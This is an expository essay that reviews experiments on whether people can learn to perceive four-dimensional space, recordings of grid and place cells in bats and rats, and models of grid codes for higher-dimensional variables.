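Universality is the hardest view to test because it allows any difference in how long people take, as long as they eventually reach the answer. The other views differ on how quickly answers come and who or what gets them first.

| Evidence | Purpose-built representation | Universality | Capacity | General learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people in four dimensions | They improve but never see the answers as they see ordinary space | They can solve every problem on paper, however slowly | Those with larger working memories go much further | With enough practice, answers come at a glance |
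| Expertise | Practice helps most where vision or another inborn module can take over | A patient novice with notes can match any expert | Experts have better memory and speed in general | Practice makes almost any subject quick to see |
| Added senses | A new signal becomes perception only if an existing module suits it | The signal saves time but adds nothing a written reading couldn't | The signal takes up room that other tasks need | The brain learns to read almost any useful signal directly |
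| Notation | The right form brings large gains with no extra memory | Notation changes the time, not what people can solve | Notation helps only by freeing working memory | A new notation helps mainly after practice |
| AI with and without built-in structure | Built-in structure wins, and the lead lasts | Both can compute the same things, at any cost | The larger system wins, whatever its structure | Built-in structure helps when data are scarce, and the lead fades |

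## Training experiments in four-dimensional space

Nobody grows up in four-dimensional space, so it is a good place to test whether people can acquire a native representation that evolution did not supply. If someone learned to see four-dimensional shapes as directly as they see a staircase, that would show that a general learner can build such a representation by itself. Learning only rules that give the right answers would show much less, because people can follow rules without a native representation. Researchers have tested this by putting people into four-dimensional computer worlds, often with only a handful of participants.

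### A fourth direction and six ways to turn

Three numbers specify any position in ordinary space by how far it is to the right, up and forward. Mathematicians can add a fourth number, w, for a direction at right angles to the other three. Pythagoras's theorem still gives distances, so two points that are 3 units apart in ordinary space and 4 units apart along w are 5 units apart altogether.

A square that moves straight up by its own width sweeps out a cube. A cube that moves by its own width along w, the fourth axis, sweeps out a hypercube, which has 16 corners and 32 edges. Eight cubes form its boundary, just as six squares form the boundary of a cube.

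A rotation mixes two directions and leaves any others unchanged. Four directions make six pairs, so a four-dimensional object can turn in six planes. Three are familiar, and the other three pair the fourth direction, w, with an ordinary one. A half-turn in the plane of left–right and w swaps an object's left and right without changing its height or depth, so it would turn a left glove into a right one. Similarly, sliding and turning a cardboard letter L on a table never makes it into its mirror image, but picking it up and flipping it over does. Most people can accept the argument about the glove without being able to picture it happening.

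According to *Higher Dimensional Graphics* (2021), every way of showing four-dimensional content to the human eye has to reduce the number of dimensions. Projection does this the way a camera does, usually by drawing things smaller the further away they are along w, the fourth axis. A hypercube then looks like a small cube inside a large one, with lines joining their corners. The two cubes are the same size, but the inner one looks smaller because it is further away along w.

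Slicing shows one three-dimensional cross-section at a time. *A Visualization Method of Four Dimensional Polytopes by Oval Display* (2016) introduces the idea through *Flatland*, a novel about creatures who live in a plane. When a sphere passes through their world, they see a circle that grows and then shrinks. Similarly, a four-dimensional ball passing through our space would look like an ordinary ball that grows and then shrinks. A hypercube entering with a cubic face first would look like a cube that suddenly appears, stays for a while and vanishes. If it entered corner first, we would see a point grow into a triangular pyramid, which would change into an eight-sided solid and back again.

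Experimenters can also turn the object and let people watch the projection or slice change, much as one turns a stone in the hand.

None of these displays is the correct one. In *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*, a review of this research, Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020) point out that light and the eye determine how a solid scene lands on the retina, but nothing determines which of infinitely many ways a four-dimensional scene should. Flat pictures are especially ambiguous. According to *A Live Experience of Four-Dimensional Structure*, people can see the flat outline of a hypercube as up to 28 different solid figures, whereas the outline of an ordinary cube has two well-known interpretations. People may therefore fail in an experiment because they can't read the display, or succeed because they have learned something about the display rather than about the space.

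### Finding the way back through a four-dimensional maze

The best-known experiment tested path integration, keeping track of the way back to the start by adding up the lengths and turns of a route. For *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008), Aflalo and Graziano had five adults steer through virtual corridors on their own computers, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. Each corridor had four straight stretches, three to six cubes long, and three right-angle bends. In the four-dimensional mazes, one bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went "hot" or "cold", their names for the two directions along w. The screen showed a projection that tinted things on the hot side red and things on the cold side blue. To a novice, a hot bend looked like a dead end. To get through, participants pressed a key that turned the view from forward towards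 hot, which put the next stretch straight ahead.

The word "Point" appeared at the end of the corridor. The subject, who could no longer see the start, turned to aim the crosshairs at where it should be. The program then displayed the error in degrees. Random aiming gives an average error of 90 degrees.

A person with no four-dimensional ability could still average an error below 90 degrees by getting three of the dimensions right. Aflalo and Graziano therefore simulated a player with perfect three-dimensional skill who always left out the first stretch. If every stretch is one unit long, the start is one unit from the end along each of four perpendicular directions, so it is √4 = 2 units away. The simulated player would point instead to where the second stretch began, which is one unit away along only three of those directions, or √3 ≈ 1.73 units in total. The angle between the two directions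 has a cosine of 1.73 / 2 = 0.866, so the error would be 30 degrees. The real stretches varied in length, and the simulated player's average error was 28 degrees, so a subject had to do clearly better than that to show four-dimensional skill.

| Subject | Four-dimensional runs | Minutes spent on them | Error, first ten runs | Error, last ten runs | Error in three dimensions, last ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
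| 1 | 194 | 323 | 97.2° | 15.7° | 17.0° |
| 2 | 82 | 189 | 78.6° | 15.6° | 13.3° |
| 3 | 52 | 98 | 64.3° | 7.6° | 11.6° |
| 4 | 62 | 242 | 62.1° | 16.8° | 6.6° |
| 5 | 164 | 215 | 72.5° | 28.1° | 14.8° |

Four of the five subjects beat the benchmark. They improved quickly at first, then stayed at a level that three-dimensional skill could explain, and then improved again. Subject 1 was stuck at about 46 degrees for 120 runs before the second improvement, while Subject 3 reached it by run 30. Subject 5 stopped taking part with a score almost exactly at the benchmark. Aflalo and Graziano concluded that the brain navigates using general rules for handling spatial information, which people can apply to other spaces with practice, rather than a built-in map of three-dimensional space.

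The benchmark is a little too easy, because a three-dimensional player could leave out the shortest stretch instead of the first. I estimate from the possible lengths that this would reduce the average error to a little over 20 degrees. The four successful subjects still did better.

### A shortcut through the maze

Ranxiao Frances Wang, a psychologist who has run several of the other experiments, raised a more serious objection. According to Ogmen and colleagues, she pointed out that people can solve the maze task algebraically, without any four-dimensional representation. Aflalo and Graziano thought they had ruled this out. Every turn exchanges two directions, so a stretch that ran ahead of the player can later lie to the side, above or on the hot side. They argued that players therefore could not treat w as a separate quantity and add it on at the end.

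Working through one of their corridors suggests otherwise. Suppose a player walks 4 cubes, turns left, walks 5, turns up, walks 3, turns hot, and walks 6. After the left turn, the start is 4 cubes to the player's left. Turning up doesn't move anything on the left, but it brings the 5 cubes that were behind the player overhead. Turning hot changes neither of these and puts the next 3 cubes on the hot side. At the end, the start is 4 cubes to the left, 5 up, 3 hot and 6 behind.

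The answer is a list of the turns, each paired with the length walked before it, plus the last length, which lies behind the player. This works because every four-dimensional maze had exactly one bend of each kind, so if a player turns only where the corridor turns, later turns don't change the lengths already paired with earlier ones. In the three-dimensional mazes, two bends could be of the same kind, which mixes up the lengths. The four-dimensional mazes were easier in that respect, which may be why Subjects 1 and 3 ended up more accurate in four dimensions than in three.

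A player can do well even without using the lengths of the stretches. If all four stretches are equal, the right aim for this corridor is 135 degrees to the left, then 35 degrees up, then 30 degrees towards hot. Leaving out the last turn gives the simulated player's 30-degree error. A player who memorized these three angles and remembered only which way each bend had gone would miss by about 12 degrees on average. Subjects 1, 2 and 4 finished with errors between 15 and 17 degrees. Only Subject 3's error of 7.6 degrees requires some use of the lengths, which the list also provides.

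This doesn't prove that anybody used such a rule. Aflalo and Graziano say they don't know what strategies their subjects used. We can't tell from the scores either, because we would expect a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement whether a subject had a geometrical insight or discovered a trick.

A smaller worry is that subjects remembered particular mazes. The program drew each maze at random from a library of 100, and Aflalo and Graziano write that subjects rarely met the same one twice. But in 194 draws from 100 mazes, more than half would on average be repeats. The repeats probably helped little, because the program showed subjects the size of their error but not the right direction. Subject 3 also improved within 30 runs, of which only about four would have been repeats.

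### Judging lengths, angles and hypervolumes

A 2009 experiment by Ambinder, Wang and colleagues, which Ogmen and colleagues describe, tested how people judge shapes instead of how they find their way. Four adults in virtual reality watched slices of four-dimensional tetrahedra, the simplest solid shapes in that space, as if walking along w. They judged the distance between two corners or the orientation of a surface, and nobody told them whether they were right. Their answers followed the true values, which accounted for between 29% and 81% of the variation in the answers, depending on the person and task.

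These subjects received no feedback, so they had little chance to learn by trial and error which cues gave good scores. But a distance is a single length even in four dimensions, as Wang later objected. If one corner appears some time after another, the delay indicates how far apart they are along w. An observer could look at the ordinary three-dimensional distance, guess somewhat higher for a longer delay, and give answers that tracked the true distances reasonably well without combining the two as Pythagoras's theorem requires.

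Wang (2009), in *A case study on human learning of four-dimensional objects in virtual reality*, tested the same kind of distance judgement. The observer could judge distance from slices that moved along w, slices of a turning object, and projections, and did not need to control the objects' movement. Success with all three displays makes it less likely that the skill depends on a quirk of one of them. But the study tested only one person, who was already experienced.

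Wang then chose a property that exists only in four dimensions. Hypervolume is the four-dimensional equivalent of volume, so doubling every edge of a hypercube multiplies its hypervolume by 16. According to Ogmen and colleagues, three adults watched rotating shapes and estimated their hypervolumes, again without feedback. Their estimates increased with the true values, with standardised coefficients between 0.44 and 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match.

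Wang concluded that people can form four-dimensional representations. The geographic information scientist Andrew Frank disputed this in a commentary, and she replied that the evidence was stronger than he allowed. A correlation of this size does not settle the dispute, because objects that look larger on the screen often have larger hypervolumes. A better test would use pairs of shapes whose projections look equally large but whose hypervolumes differ.

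### Turning and recognising hypercubes

In a 2018 study described by Ogmen and colleagues, Miwa and colleagues projected a hypercube into virtual space, with each of its eight sides in a different colour. Subjects changed their viewpoint by moving the projection's vanishing points, the places where parallel lines seem to meet. After exploring for up to three hours, they had to steer to a series of checkpoints. Eight of the twelve subjects reached at least 70% of the checkpoints, three did poorly and one dropped out.

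Miwa and colleagues also showed people several views of a coloured hypercube and asked, for example, which colour was opposite green. Seven of twelve scored at least 70%. This question also has a shortcut. A person can't see two opposite faces of a solid cube at once, so colours that appear together can't be opposites. The same is true of a hypercube's sides if the view hides the far ones, and someone who knows this can find the answer by elimination. The vanishing points and colours were also displayed throughout, so the results show that people can learn to use this display, but perhaps nothing more.

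*Expertise and Experience in VR-supported learning* (Collins, Regenbrecht and Langlotz, 2021) reports the largest of these experiments, with 22 people from mathematics and physics and 48 from other fields. The idea dates from 1971, when the researcher P. Arnold proposed letting people turn a hypercube with six dials, one for each plane of rotation, to see whether they would reach a "deep non-verbal comprehension" of it. Collins and colleagues used a headset and two hand controllers instead. Participants judged which of 50 figures were real hypercubes, when half were impossible. They also had eight minutes to rotate a hypercube until it matched a target, and there were eight targets. Then they played with a hypercube for ten minutes and did both tests again.

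Both groups got better at spotting real hypercubes. Before the ten minutes of play, 58% of the figures people accepted as hypercubes were real, and afterwards 67% were. The specialists reached 74% and the others 64%. At matching, the specialists improved from about 3.1 targets to 3.8, while the others stayed at about 2.9. This suggests that theoretical knowledge helps people learn from the experience. But every participant played, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from taking the same tests twice. The groups also differed in more than their knowledge, and some participants said they were still trying one axis after another to see what happened. Collins and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had fully reached Arnold's comprehension.

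An earlier run of the experiment gives another reason for caution. People who had used a flat stereoscopic screen did better than 11 untrained people on a paper test of hypercube pictures, but people who had used the headset did not. Collins and colleagues think the stereoscopic screen looked more like the paper, so some of what people learned may have been how the pictures looked.

In *4D Exploring System for Intuitive Understanding of 4D Space*, Igarashi and Sawada (2023) had ten science students with no special knowledge of four-dimensional space explore a virtual maze of five connected hypercubes until they could solve it three times in a row, each in under a minute. The fastest student needed about three minutes in all and the slowest nearly an hour. Half of the students could switch to an ordinary three-dimensional slice, which they found helpful, though their times weren't significantly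 better. When asked whether they felt they understood four-dimensional space, all ten said no. They may have misjudged their own understanding, but learning to do the task did not make them feel that they understood the space.

Mental rotation can be compared more directly with ordinary vision, because Shepard and Metzler's experiment gives a pattern to look for. *The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, adapts their block figures to four dimensions and shows people flat projections of them. In a pilot experiment, people judged whether two figures were the same or mirror images. With new figures and no feedback, they did little better than guessing. With feedback they did reliably better, and with a single figure that had become familiar they were nearly always right, even without feedback. A thesis pilot deserves little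 weight by itself. But someone who could mentally rotate four-dimensional objects should not depend so much on familiarity with the object, so the results look more like people learning what one object looks like from many sides.

### Telling a rigid hypercube from a wobbling one

He, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces*, studied something closer to visual perception. When a rigid hypercube rotates in a plane that includes w, its projection stretches and folds, so it doesn't look rigid. If people can still tell it from a hypercube that is actually changing shape, their visual system may be working out what happens in four dimensions.

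Subjects looked through a virtual-reality headset at two wire-frame objects, one above the other, which were either both cubes or both hypercubes. Both objects rotated, but one also deformed. Subjects had three seconds to choose the rigid one, and then rated their confidence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment the headset was fixed on a rack, and in the second subjects could move their heads.

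| Condition | Cubes | Hypercubes |
|---|---|---|
| Head still, left–right deformation | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Head still, up–down deformation | 61.8% | 71.8% |
| Head still, in–out deformation | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Head free, up–down deformation | 96.6% | 92.3% |
| Head free, in–out deformation | 97.0% | 89.2% |

He and colleagues describe performance on hypercubes as comparable to that on cubes, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant in either experiment. But they tested only six students, one of whom was an author of the paper, and excluded another who was close to guessing. With the remaining five, a test can easily miss a real difference. When people could move their heads, they made two to four times as many mistakes with hypercubes as with cubes. The p-value was 0.06, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about six times in a hundred if there were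 no real difference. People were also significantly slower with hypercubes (p = 0.04), although the paper's discussion mentions no significant difference in speed. To show that two performances are equal, researchers have to choose beforehand the largest gap they would ignore and then show that their data exclude a larger one.

Including an author as a participant is less of a problem here than in a study where people report what they see, because each answer is either right or wrong. But an author knows how the deformation works and what to look for, and one of five participants has a large effect on the average.

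The task may not require four dimensions either. The deforming object had the same rotation as the rigid one plus an extra shear, so a subject could pick whichever object moved less irregularly. He and colleagues reply that people weren't relying on three-dimensional shape cues, because making the shapes more irregular didn't affect accuracy. That result is evidence against memorised outlines, but subjects could still have used the extra movement, which remains visible however irregular the object is.

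Even so, people often answered correctly in well under a second, which is too fast for the kind of bookkeeping used to solve the mazes. Their accuracy and speed also did not improve significantly between sessions, and He and colleagues infer that people were using visual machinery they already had. The researchers call the result "3 1/2 D perception" because people could extract and use four-dimensional information but showed no evidence of a full four-dimensional experience.

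### What would count as an intuition

Having a native representation of four-dimensional space is different from feeling as if one sees in four dimensions. Ogmen and colleagues recall experiments in which people wore glasses that turned the world upside down. With practice they could ride a bicycle through city streets, although the world generally still looked upside down to them. A native representation doesn't need to come with a vivid experience, but it should let a person answer questions they never practised, which a procedure usually can't do.

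The maze could be changed to test this. Suppose a player who has learned the list of turns meets a corridor of four equal stretches, with turns left, hot and left again between them. The last stretch runs in the opposite direction to the first and cancels it, so the start lies only to the left and the hot side. The list puts the start partly behind the player, which is wrong by 30 degrees. Someone with a sense of the space should notice that the corridor has doubled back, as people do in a building. It would be better still to train people on projections and test them on slices, or to train them on mazes and then ask about gloves.

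Speed would be useful evidence that a player sees where the start is, but it wouldn't be conclusive, since a well-practised procedure also becomes fast. Another test would be to make people count backwards aloud while they walk through the maze. This should hurt a player who is keeping a list of turns and lengths in working memory much more than one who sees where the start is. The five subjects in Aflalo and Graziano's experiment averaged between one and four minutes per four-dimensional run, including the walking, so they had plenty of time to keep a list.

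So far the results fit best with the view that people improve without coming to see the answers, but they are weak evidence against general learning. The longest training in the maze experiment was under five and a half hours, less than a baby spends awake in a day, and Collins and colleagues gave people ten minutes of free play. Adults might need years, or might have lost the ability in childhood, as Ogmen and colleagues suggest. The capacity view predicts that people with larger working memories will get further, but Aflalo and Graziano didn't measure working memory and had too few subjects to explain why Subject 3 learned so much faster than Subject 1. Some mathematicians who have worked on four-dimensional problems for decades report seeing in four dimensions, but these experiments were meant to provide better evidence than such reports.

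Ogmen and colleagues also propose measuring brain activity. If activity in the areas that represent ordinary space predicted people's answers about four-dimensional space, this would support the idea that those people had extended their spatial sense. However, the researchers note that brain responses to a colour cue or a familiar picture could also predict the right answers.

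## Recordings of how the brain codes space in two, three and more dimensions

Recordings from neurons give more direct evidence of how the brain codes space than scores on maze or shape tests do, because researchers can track an animal's position and see where each neuron fires. For decades these recordings came from animals on flat surfaces. More recently, neuroscientists have recorded from animals that fly and climb, and have looked for the same kind of code in people thinking about things other than places.

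### Cells for places, distances and directions

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus, a brain region mammals need for navigation. It fires when the animal enters one small area, its place field, and is mostly silent elsewhere. Different place cells have different fields, so the set of active cells indicates the animal's location. A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular way, regardless of where the animal is. According to *Neural Correlates of Spatial Navigation in Primate Hippocampus*, researchers first found both kinds in rats and later in bats.

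Grid cells are in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each one fires at many spots, which form a pattern of equilateral triangles on a flat floor. The pattern is called hexagonal because every spot has six neighbours at the same distance. This equal spacing could provide a measure of distance for path integration.

A single grid cell leaves the animal's position ambiguous, because it fires in the same way at each of its spots. Grid cells come in groups, called grid modules, that share spacing and orientation. A grid module is much smaller than a module that handles a whole faculty like vision. If one grid module's pattern repeats every 30 centimetres along a corridor and another's every 50, the combined pattern repeats only every 150. A few grid modules can therefore cover a large area without ambiguity.

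### Coins on a table and oranges in a pyramid

Coins pushed together on a table form the same hexagonal pattern, with six coins around each one. For a given distance between neighbours, this pattern fits about 15% more spots into an area than a square pattern. *A Plane-Dependent Model of 3D Grid Cells* describes it as the most efficient packing in two dimensions, and theorists expected an equally efficient pattern in three.

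Equal balls pack most densely when stacked the way a greengrocer stacks oranges, in hexagonal layers with each layer resting in the hollows of the one below. Each ball touches twelve others. The layers can alternate between two positions, which gives a hexagonal close-packed lattice, or cycle through three, which gives a face-centred cubic one. Both fit about 41% more balls into a space than a cubic grid with each ball directly above another. Nachum Ulanovsky, whose laboratory ran the bat experiments described below, told Weizmann USA that he and many others had expected to see "hexagonally stacked balls".

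The prediction assumes that an animal needs equally fine resolution in every direction. *Probable nature of higher-dimensional symmetries underlying mammalian grid-cell activity patterns*, one of the theoretical papers behind it, acknowledges that animals living on surfaces might not need a full three-dimensional code, so the code could differ between species.

### Bats in flight and rats on climbing bars

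Yartsev and Ulanovsky (2013) recorded wirelessly from the hippocampus of five Egyptian fruit bats as they flew around a room. Of 139 neurons, 73 were active in flight, and 55 of those were place cells. Their place fields were about a metre across, and 75 of the 82 fields were statistically indistinguishable from spheres. The bats' place cells therefore encoded height about as finely as horizontal position.

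Grid cells gave a different result. In *Locally ordered representation of 3D space in the entorhinal cortex*, Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues (2021) recorded 125 cells from four flying bats and focused on the 66 that fired in ten or more separate places. They compared each cell's firing pattern with about three million shifted, rotated and stretched versions of the two predicted lattices. Three cells fitted the face-centred cubic lattice, about as many as expected by chance, and none fitted the other.

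However, in 14 to 20 of the 66 cells, depending on the statistical test, neighbouring fields were a fairly constant distance apart, although the angles between them followed no rule. Ginosar and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation by treating fields as particles that repel each other when close and attract each other when further apart. The simulated fields settled into hexagons in a very low room, but in a high room they stayed roughly regular distances apart without forming a lattice.

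One weakness of the study by Ginosar and colleagues is that the bats were too tired to both fly and crawl enough in one session. The researchers therefore classified cells as grid cells based on the regular distances between their firing fields in flight, without checking that the same cells fired in a hexagonal pattern on a flat surface.

Grieves, Jedidi-Ayoub and colleagues (2021), in *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats*, did make that check. They recorded rats on a flat floor, then in a climbing frame about a metre on each side, then on the floor again. The rats were used to climbing, having lived for at least eight weeks in large cages lined with chicken wire. Of the 115 grid cells found in seven rats, the main analysis used the 47 with stable grids in both floor sessions. In the frame, these cells still fired in stable places, but the fields were larger, further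 apart and scattered as if at random, without even the regular distances found in bats.

Each cell had only about three fields in the frame, which makes a lattice hard to recognise, though the analysis did detect lattices in simulated cells. The rats also moved mostly along the bars and preferred horizontal ones, whereas bats can fly in any direction. Grieves and colleagues think this explains the difference between the species. They compare the cells with silica, which can set as a regular crystal (quartz), a glass with only local order, or an amorphous solid, depending on the conditions.

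These results partly fit Aflalo and Graziano's claim that the brain has no fixed three-dimensional map, since nobody found the regular lattice such a map might have had. But a code without a regular lattice could still be limited to three dimensions.

Head direction also becomes harder to code as dimensions are added, because specifying a direction takes one angle on a floor and two in ordinary space, and would take three in four-dimensional space. In Ginosar and colleagues' bats, 51 of the 125 cells responded to horizontal direction, 18 to the tilt of the head up or down, and only 8 to both. *Modeling hippocampal spatial cells in rodents navigating in 3D environments* describes conflicting findings in rats. One group found that the cells respond mainly to horizontal direction, and another found that they respond in all three dimensions.

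### Flat maps with height added

Jeffery, Jovalekic and colleagues (2013) had proposed that mammals represent three-dimensional space by joining together flat maps, rather than making a single map of it. In this "bicoded" model, each flat map is attached to a surface that the animal moves on, and the brain codes the direction at right angles to the surface separately and more crudely. The result would be like a street map that shows where each tower block is, with the floor noted in the margin.

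Several recordings suggest that the surface an animal moves on affects how its brain codes space. *Grid cells on steeply sloping terrain* reports evidence from rats on steep slopes for "planar rather than volumetric encoding". On a 1998 space shuttle flight, rats ran in weightlessness along a track that turned through right angles in three dimensions. *How environmental movement constraints shape the neural code for space* describes place fields that looked normal, as though they depended on the track's surface and not on its position in the surrounding space.

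In *Navigating in a volumetric world*, Burt de Perera, Holbrook and colleagues accepted part of the model, agreeing that animals probably code the plane of movement separately from the axis at right angles to it. But they doubted that the code for that axis could lack distances, because an animal would need them to work out a new route upwards. Holmes and Wolff (2013) suggested, based on research into how people talk about space, that the split might be a feature of spatial perception in general instead of navigation.

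Recordings from place cells in flying bats are evidence against the model, at least for bats. Recordings from the climbing rats, which Jeffery also helped to study, are evidence against its strongest form, because most of the rats' grid cells had fields at particular heights. If the code had left out height, the fields would have been vertical columns, but only about one cell in eight showed any sign of hexagonally arranged columns. However, the rats' firing patterns were less stable vertically than horizontally, which fits a cruder code for height.

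Qi and Yartsev (2026) describe new recordings that give evidence for a different kind of flat map in a June preprint, *A Two-Dimensional Grid-Cell Code for Three-Dimensional Navigation in Freely Flying Bats*. They report that individual flights, in the wild and in the laboratory, tend to keep to a plane, which can be tilted and needn't match any surface. Within that plane, grid cells fired in a hexagonal pattern, and the combined activity of cells in a grid module had the two-dimensional, repeating structure that theorists expect from a flat grid.

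If Qi and Yartsev are right, a map that pools flights in many different planes would overlay tilted hexagons and could look disordered. This might explain part of what Ginosar and colleagues saw, but it isn't obvious that it explains all of it, because their fields were stable and bats flew through them in various directions. Qi and Yartsev's account would also mean that an animal can navigate in three dimensions with a two-dimensional code, by aligning the code with whatever plane it is using.

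The same trick might work in a four-dimensional maze. Each right-angle bend in a corridor lies in one plane, so a player could handle the bends one at a time without having a four-dimensional map. No one has tested this.

### Birds with long necks

Some researchers think that grid cells also organise knowledge unrelated to places. Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, taught people a "space" of cartoon birds. One dimension was neck length and the other was leg length, so a bird whose neck and legs were both growing was moving diagonally through the space. As *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes the task, people learned which birds went with which Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more seconds, and then chose a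 symbol.

A scanner that measures blood flow can't detect single grid cells. But a hexagonal grid has six directions, 60 degrees apart, that run along its rows of spots. If many cells share the same orientation, the signal should rise and fall six times as the direction of movement turns through a full circle. Constantinescu and colleagues found this pattern in brain regions that closely resembled those active when people navigate real places. The pattern was consistent between sessions more than a week apart.

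Later work extended the idea to other people's traits. In *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*, people learned how competent and how popular a set of entrepreneurs were, as if these were two coordinates. But the hexagonal pattern does not appear everywhere. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* reports an exception, as its title indicates.

Researchers also disagree about whether the code is originally spatial. Mok and Love (2019), in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells*, trained a general learning algorithm that groups similar inputs together. It developed units resembling place and grid cells when its inputs were positions spread evenly over a floor, and groupings closer to human categories when they were concepts, which are spread unevenly over more dimensions. On this account, a general learner produces hexagonal patterns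 like those of grid cells when its inputs evenly cover a flat space, which supports the view that native representations can come from learning alone. But a simulation doesn't show that brains learn this way.

### How two flat grids can fix a position in four dimensions

Neck length and leg length are only two dimensions. Klukas, Lewis and Fiete (2020), in *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells*, worked out how two-dimensional grids could represent more. In their model, each grid module takes in a different mixture of all the dimensions, and the position can be determined only from all the modules together.

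A simplified example uses two modules whose patterns are square tiles, instead of hexagons, with sides of 10 units. Each module registers a position along each side of its tile, starting again at 0 on reaching 10. The animal's position has four coordinates, x, y, z and w, each at least 0 and less than 5. The first module registers x + z along one side of its tile and y + w along the other. The second likewise registers x − z and y − w.

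An animal at (3, 4, 2, 1) puts the first module at (5, 5) and the second at (1, 3). The first module alone can't distinguish this position from (4, 2, 1, 3), which also gives (5, 5). But there the second module would be at (3, 9), since −1 wraps around to 9. With both modules, the position follows by simple arithmetic:

- x = (5 + 1) / 2 = 3
- z = (5 − 1) / 2 = 2
- y = (5 + 3) / 2 = 4
- w = (5 − 3) / 2 = 1

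If the animal returns to a flat floor, where z and w stay at 0, both modules register x and y. The range over which positions are unambiguous then doubles from 5 units to 10, with no rewiring. Klukas and colleagues found the same trade-off between range and number of dimensions in their simulations.

Combining flat (two-dimensional) grid modules takes far fewer neurons than using a single high-dimensional grid. To distinguish ten steps in each of four dimensions, a single four-dimensional grid needs about 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 cells, while two flat modules of 100 cells each need 200 in total. Klukas and colleagues put the number of grid modules at four to eight. Each can represent two dimensions, so the system could in principle represent eight to sixteen.

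Recordings can test the theory. A flat grid that encodes three-dimensional position can't detect movement in one direction, so its fields should stretch into bands along that direction, which should differ between modules. Klukas and colleagues write that an absence of bands along every dimension would count against the theory. They suggest that the rounded fields seen in flying bats come from cells that combine signals from several modules.

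That defence is harder to apply to the climbing rats, because Grieves and colleagues had confirmed that the rats' cells made normal hexagonal grids on the floor, which a cell combining modules with different spacings should not do. The few columns the team found were all vertical, whereas the theory predicts bands in different directions. Qi and Yartsev's bats support one of the theory's assumptions, that a module's activity stays two-dimensional in flight. But the bats' grids line up with the plane of each flight, whereas the theory proposes a fixed mixture of all the dimensions.

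Even if the theory is right, the modules need a signal for how far the animal has moved in each dimension. When people walk, this signal comes from their eyes, muscles and sense of balance. Someone in a maze with "hot" and "cold" directions would have to learn to turn a tinted picture into a signal for movement along w. On this theory, that would be the hard part of acquiring a sense of four-dimensional space, because the grids that could represent the position would already exist.

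### Recognising a pattern after it has turned

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, in *Space as a scaffold for rotational generalisation of abstract concepts*, asked whether people can treat an abstract space as they treat a physical one. They tested 558 people online and did not record brain activity. Each trial presented four items in a row from a four-by-four grid of possibilities. In one version the items were shapes that varied in, for example, colour and spikiness; in another, tones; and in a third, positions of a star on the screen.

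People learned to sort the sequences into three categories, each defined by a pattern of steps through the grid, such as north-east, then west, then south-east. For shapes, one compass axis might be colour and the other spikiness. The experiment tested whether people would put a sequence into the same category after the whole pattern was rotated, so that the steps became north-west, south and north-east. Most people do this easily with objects, for example when they recognise an upside-down teapot.

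The table gives the number of people whose answers fitted recognition of the turned patterns, out of those whose answers weren't simply random.

| What people did first | Tested on tones | Tested on shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 26 | 0 of 38 |
| Learned patterns of places, some of them turned, then paired each place with a tone or shape | 29 of 37 | 36 of 40 |
| The same, but with no turned patterns among the places | 16 of 32 | 22 of 30 |
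| Only paired each place with a tone or shape | 9 of 30 | 12 of 19 |
| Learned patterns of shapes, none of them turned, then paired each shape with a tone | 1 of 30 | not tested |

With star positions, 35 of 41 people recognised the rotated patterns without preparation. With tones and shapes, people without preparation had attended to one feature, such as spikiness, and ignored the other. Attending to one feature was enough for perfect scores in training but did not help once the patterns were rotated.

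The first row of the table therefore shows only that people didn't need to use both features, not that they couldn't have. The control groups are more informative. In one, people learned patterns of shapes and then had to sort tones. The training included turned patterns, so attending to one feature no longer worked, and most people answered at random. Inattention doesn't explain their failure either, because many people in the control groups had attended to both features well enough to pair shapes with tones.

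The experiment is good evidence that the form of a representation matters apart from capacity. Nobody's working memory grew between the first day and the second, but people learned where on a screen each tone belonged, and many could then recognise patterns they had previously missed, much as Bob sees Ann's double threat once the numbers are in a square.

It is less clear whether this shows a flexible code or dependence on a spatial one. The system that handles places is evidently flexible enough to represent tones and shapes after a day's practice. But people succeeded only after giving the tones and shapes positions in a space they could already represent. Some may also have pictured each tone at a position on the screen, which would translate the tones into a native representation rather than create a new one.

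The difference matters a great deal for four-dimensional geometry. Colour and spikiness can be laid out on a flat screen because there are only two of them. Four features that vary independently can't be, and the experiment doesn't show how people would handle them. One could find out by training people on sequences with four features and then rotating the patterns in a plane they had never practised.

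### Recording someone who is learning

Recordings show the format of a code in a brain that can already do the task. The bats were wild-caught adults that had been flying all their lives. Recordings from them and from the rats cannot show whether a person who trained for months in an unfamiliar kind of space would gain a new code or keep translating into the old one.

Researchers could adapt the scanner method to find out. They could scan people before and after weeks of training in Aflalo and Graziano's mazes, asking them in the scanner to imagine moving in directions that combine left and "hot". If their brains had come to treat w as a direction like any other, the signal should rise and fall six times over a full circle of these directions after training, but not before. The researchers would still have to rule out that the signal was a response to the colours.

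A positive result would not show what the signal does. In the preprint *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, Yu, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had people learn the positions of several targets, which then all rotated together without warning. People adjusted quickly by using the targets' positions relative to one another. A grid-like signal in the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, rotated too, but only after their behaviour had changed, so it can't have been what allowed them to adjust so fast. Similarly, a person might learn to get through a four-dimensional maze by some other means, such as the list of turns and lengths, and develop a grid-like code for it only later.

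## How mathematicians reason about spaces they cannot picture

Some mathematicians work on spaces of many dimensions for their whole careers, far longer than the few hours people spent training in four-dimensional mazes. If practice alone could give a person a native representation of such a space, these mathematicians would be the most likely to have one. Most of them instead describe ways of getting the right answer without picturing the space. Two problems about balls in boxes help explain why they need these methods.

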